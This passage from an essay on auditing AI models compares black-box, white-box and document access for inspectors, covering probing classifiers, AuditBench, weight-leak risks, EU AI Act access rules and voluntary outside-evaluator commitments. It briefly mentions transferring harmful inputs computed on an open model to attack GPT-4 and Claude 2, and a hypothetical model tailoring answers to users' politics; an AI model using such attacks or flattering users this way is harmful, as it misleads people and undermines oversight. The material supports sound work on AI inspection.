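White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem does *not* exist. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. A black-box inspector can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. A white-box inspector can try to train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do it, the model probably can't adapt its answers to that information. But a single classifier might fail because it was the wrong kind, and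 a successful one would show that the information is in the model, not that the model uses it.

Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. This is convincing as a claim about what inspectors could do, since white-box access includes everything that black-box access does. But real inspectors have limited time and imperfect tools, and in AuditBench's auditing games the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. Black-box inspectors can also sometimes borrow white-box methods. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating harmful inputs using an openly available model and then trying them on the closed ones.

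Documents can reveal things that even a complete set of weights may not. If records show that the people who rated a model's answers during training were an unrepresentative group, an inspector knows which biases to test for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal reports can show whether a developer found a problem before release and what it did about it. But documents can be wrong or out of date, so an inspector also needs access to the system to check them.

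In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is partly right for a trained network, because the source code reveals little about what the network has learned. But the code may reveal exactly how the developer trained the network and what filters surround it.

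Developers have good reason to worry that inspectors could leak a model. One solution is to let inspectors run their own analyses on the developer's computers without copying the weights. Even then, results that look harmless can reveal weights. If inspectors can see that a neuron has an activation of 0.3 and contributes 0.6 to a neuron in the next layer, they can calculate that the weight between them is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. Inspectors could also work at the developer's site, as more than 300 experts from about 80 countries do at nuclear facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

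The AI Act, which became law in 2024, now gives European regulators some of this access. Developers of general-purpose models must document their design choices and the reasons for them, their training methods, and the type and origin of their data. The European Commission's AI Office can request these documents, and the Commission can also evaluate a model and ask for access to it, including its source code. According to the *National Law Review*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

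The required documents must also cover what a model is designed to optimise for and, where applicable, the relevance of its different parameters. A developer can easily meet the first requirement by describing the training objective, but can't explain the role of each of billions of weights, because nobody knows how to work that out.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same. The commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend on whether the evaluators can run their own tests on the weights, read internal reports and publish unwelcome findings. Evaluators inside a company could also ask its staff about decisions that nobody wrote down, and so learn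 some of what Naur thought documents couldn't pass on.
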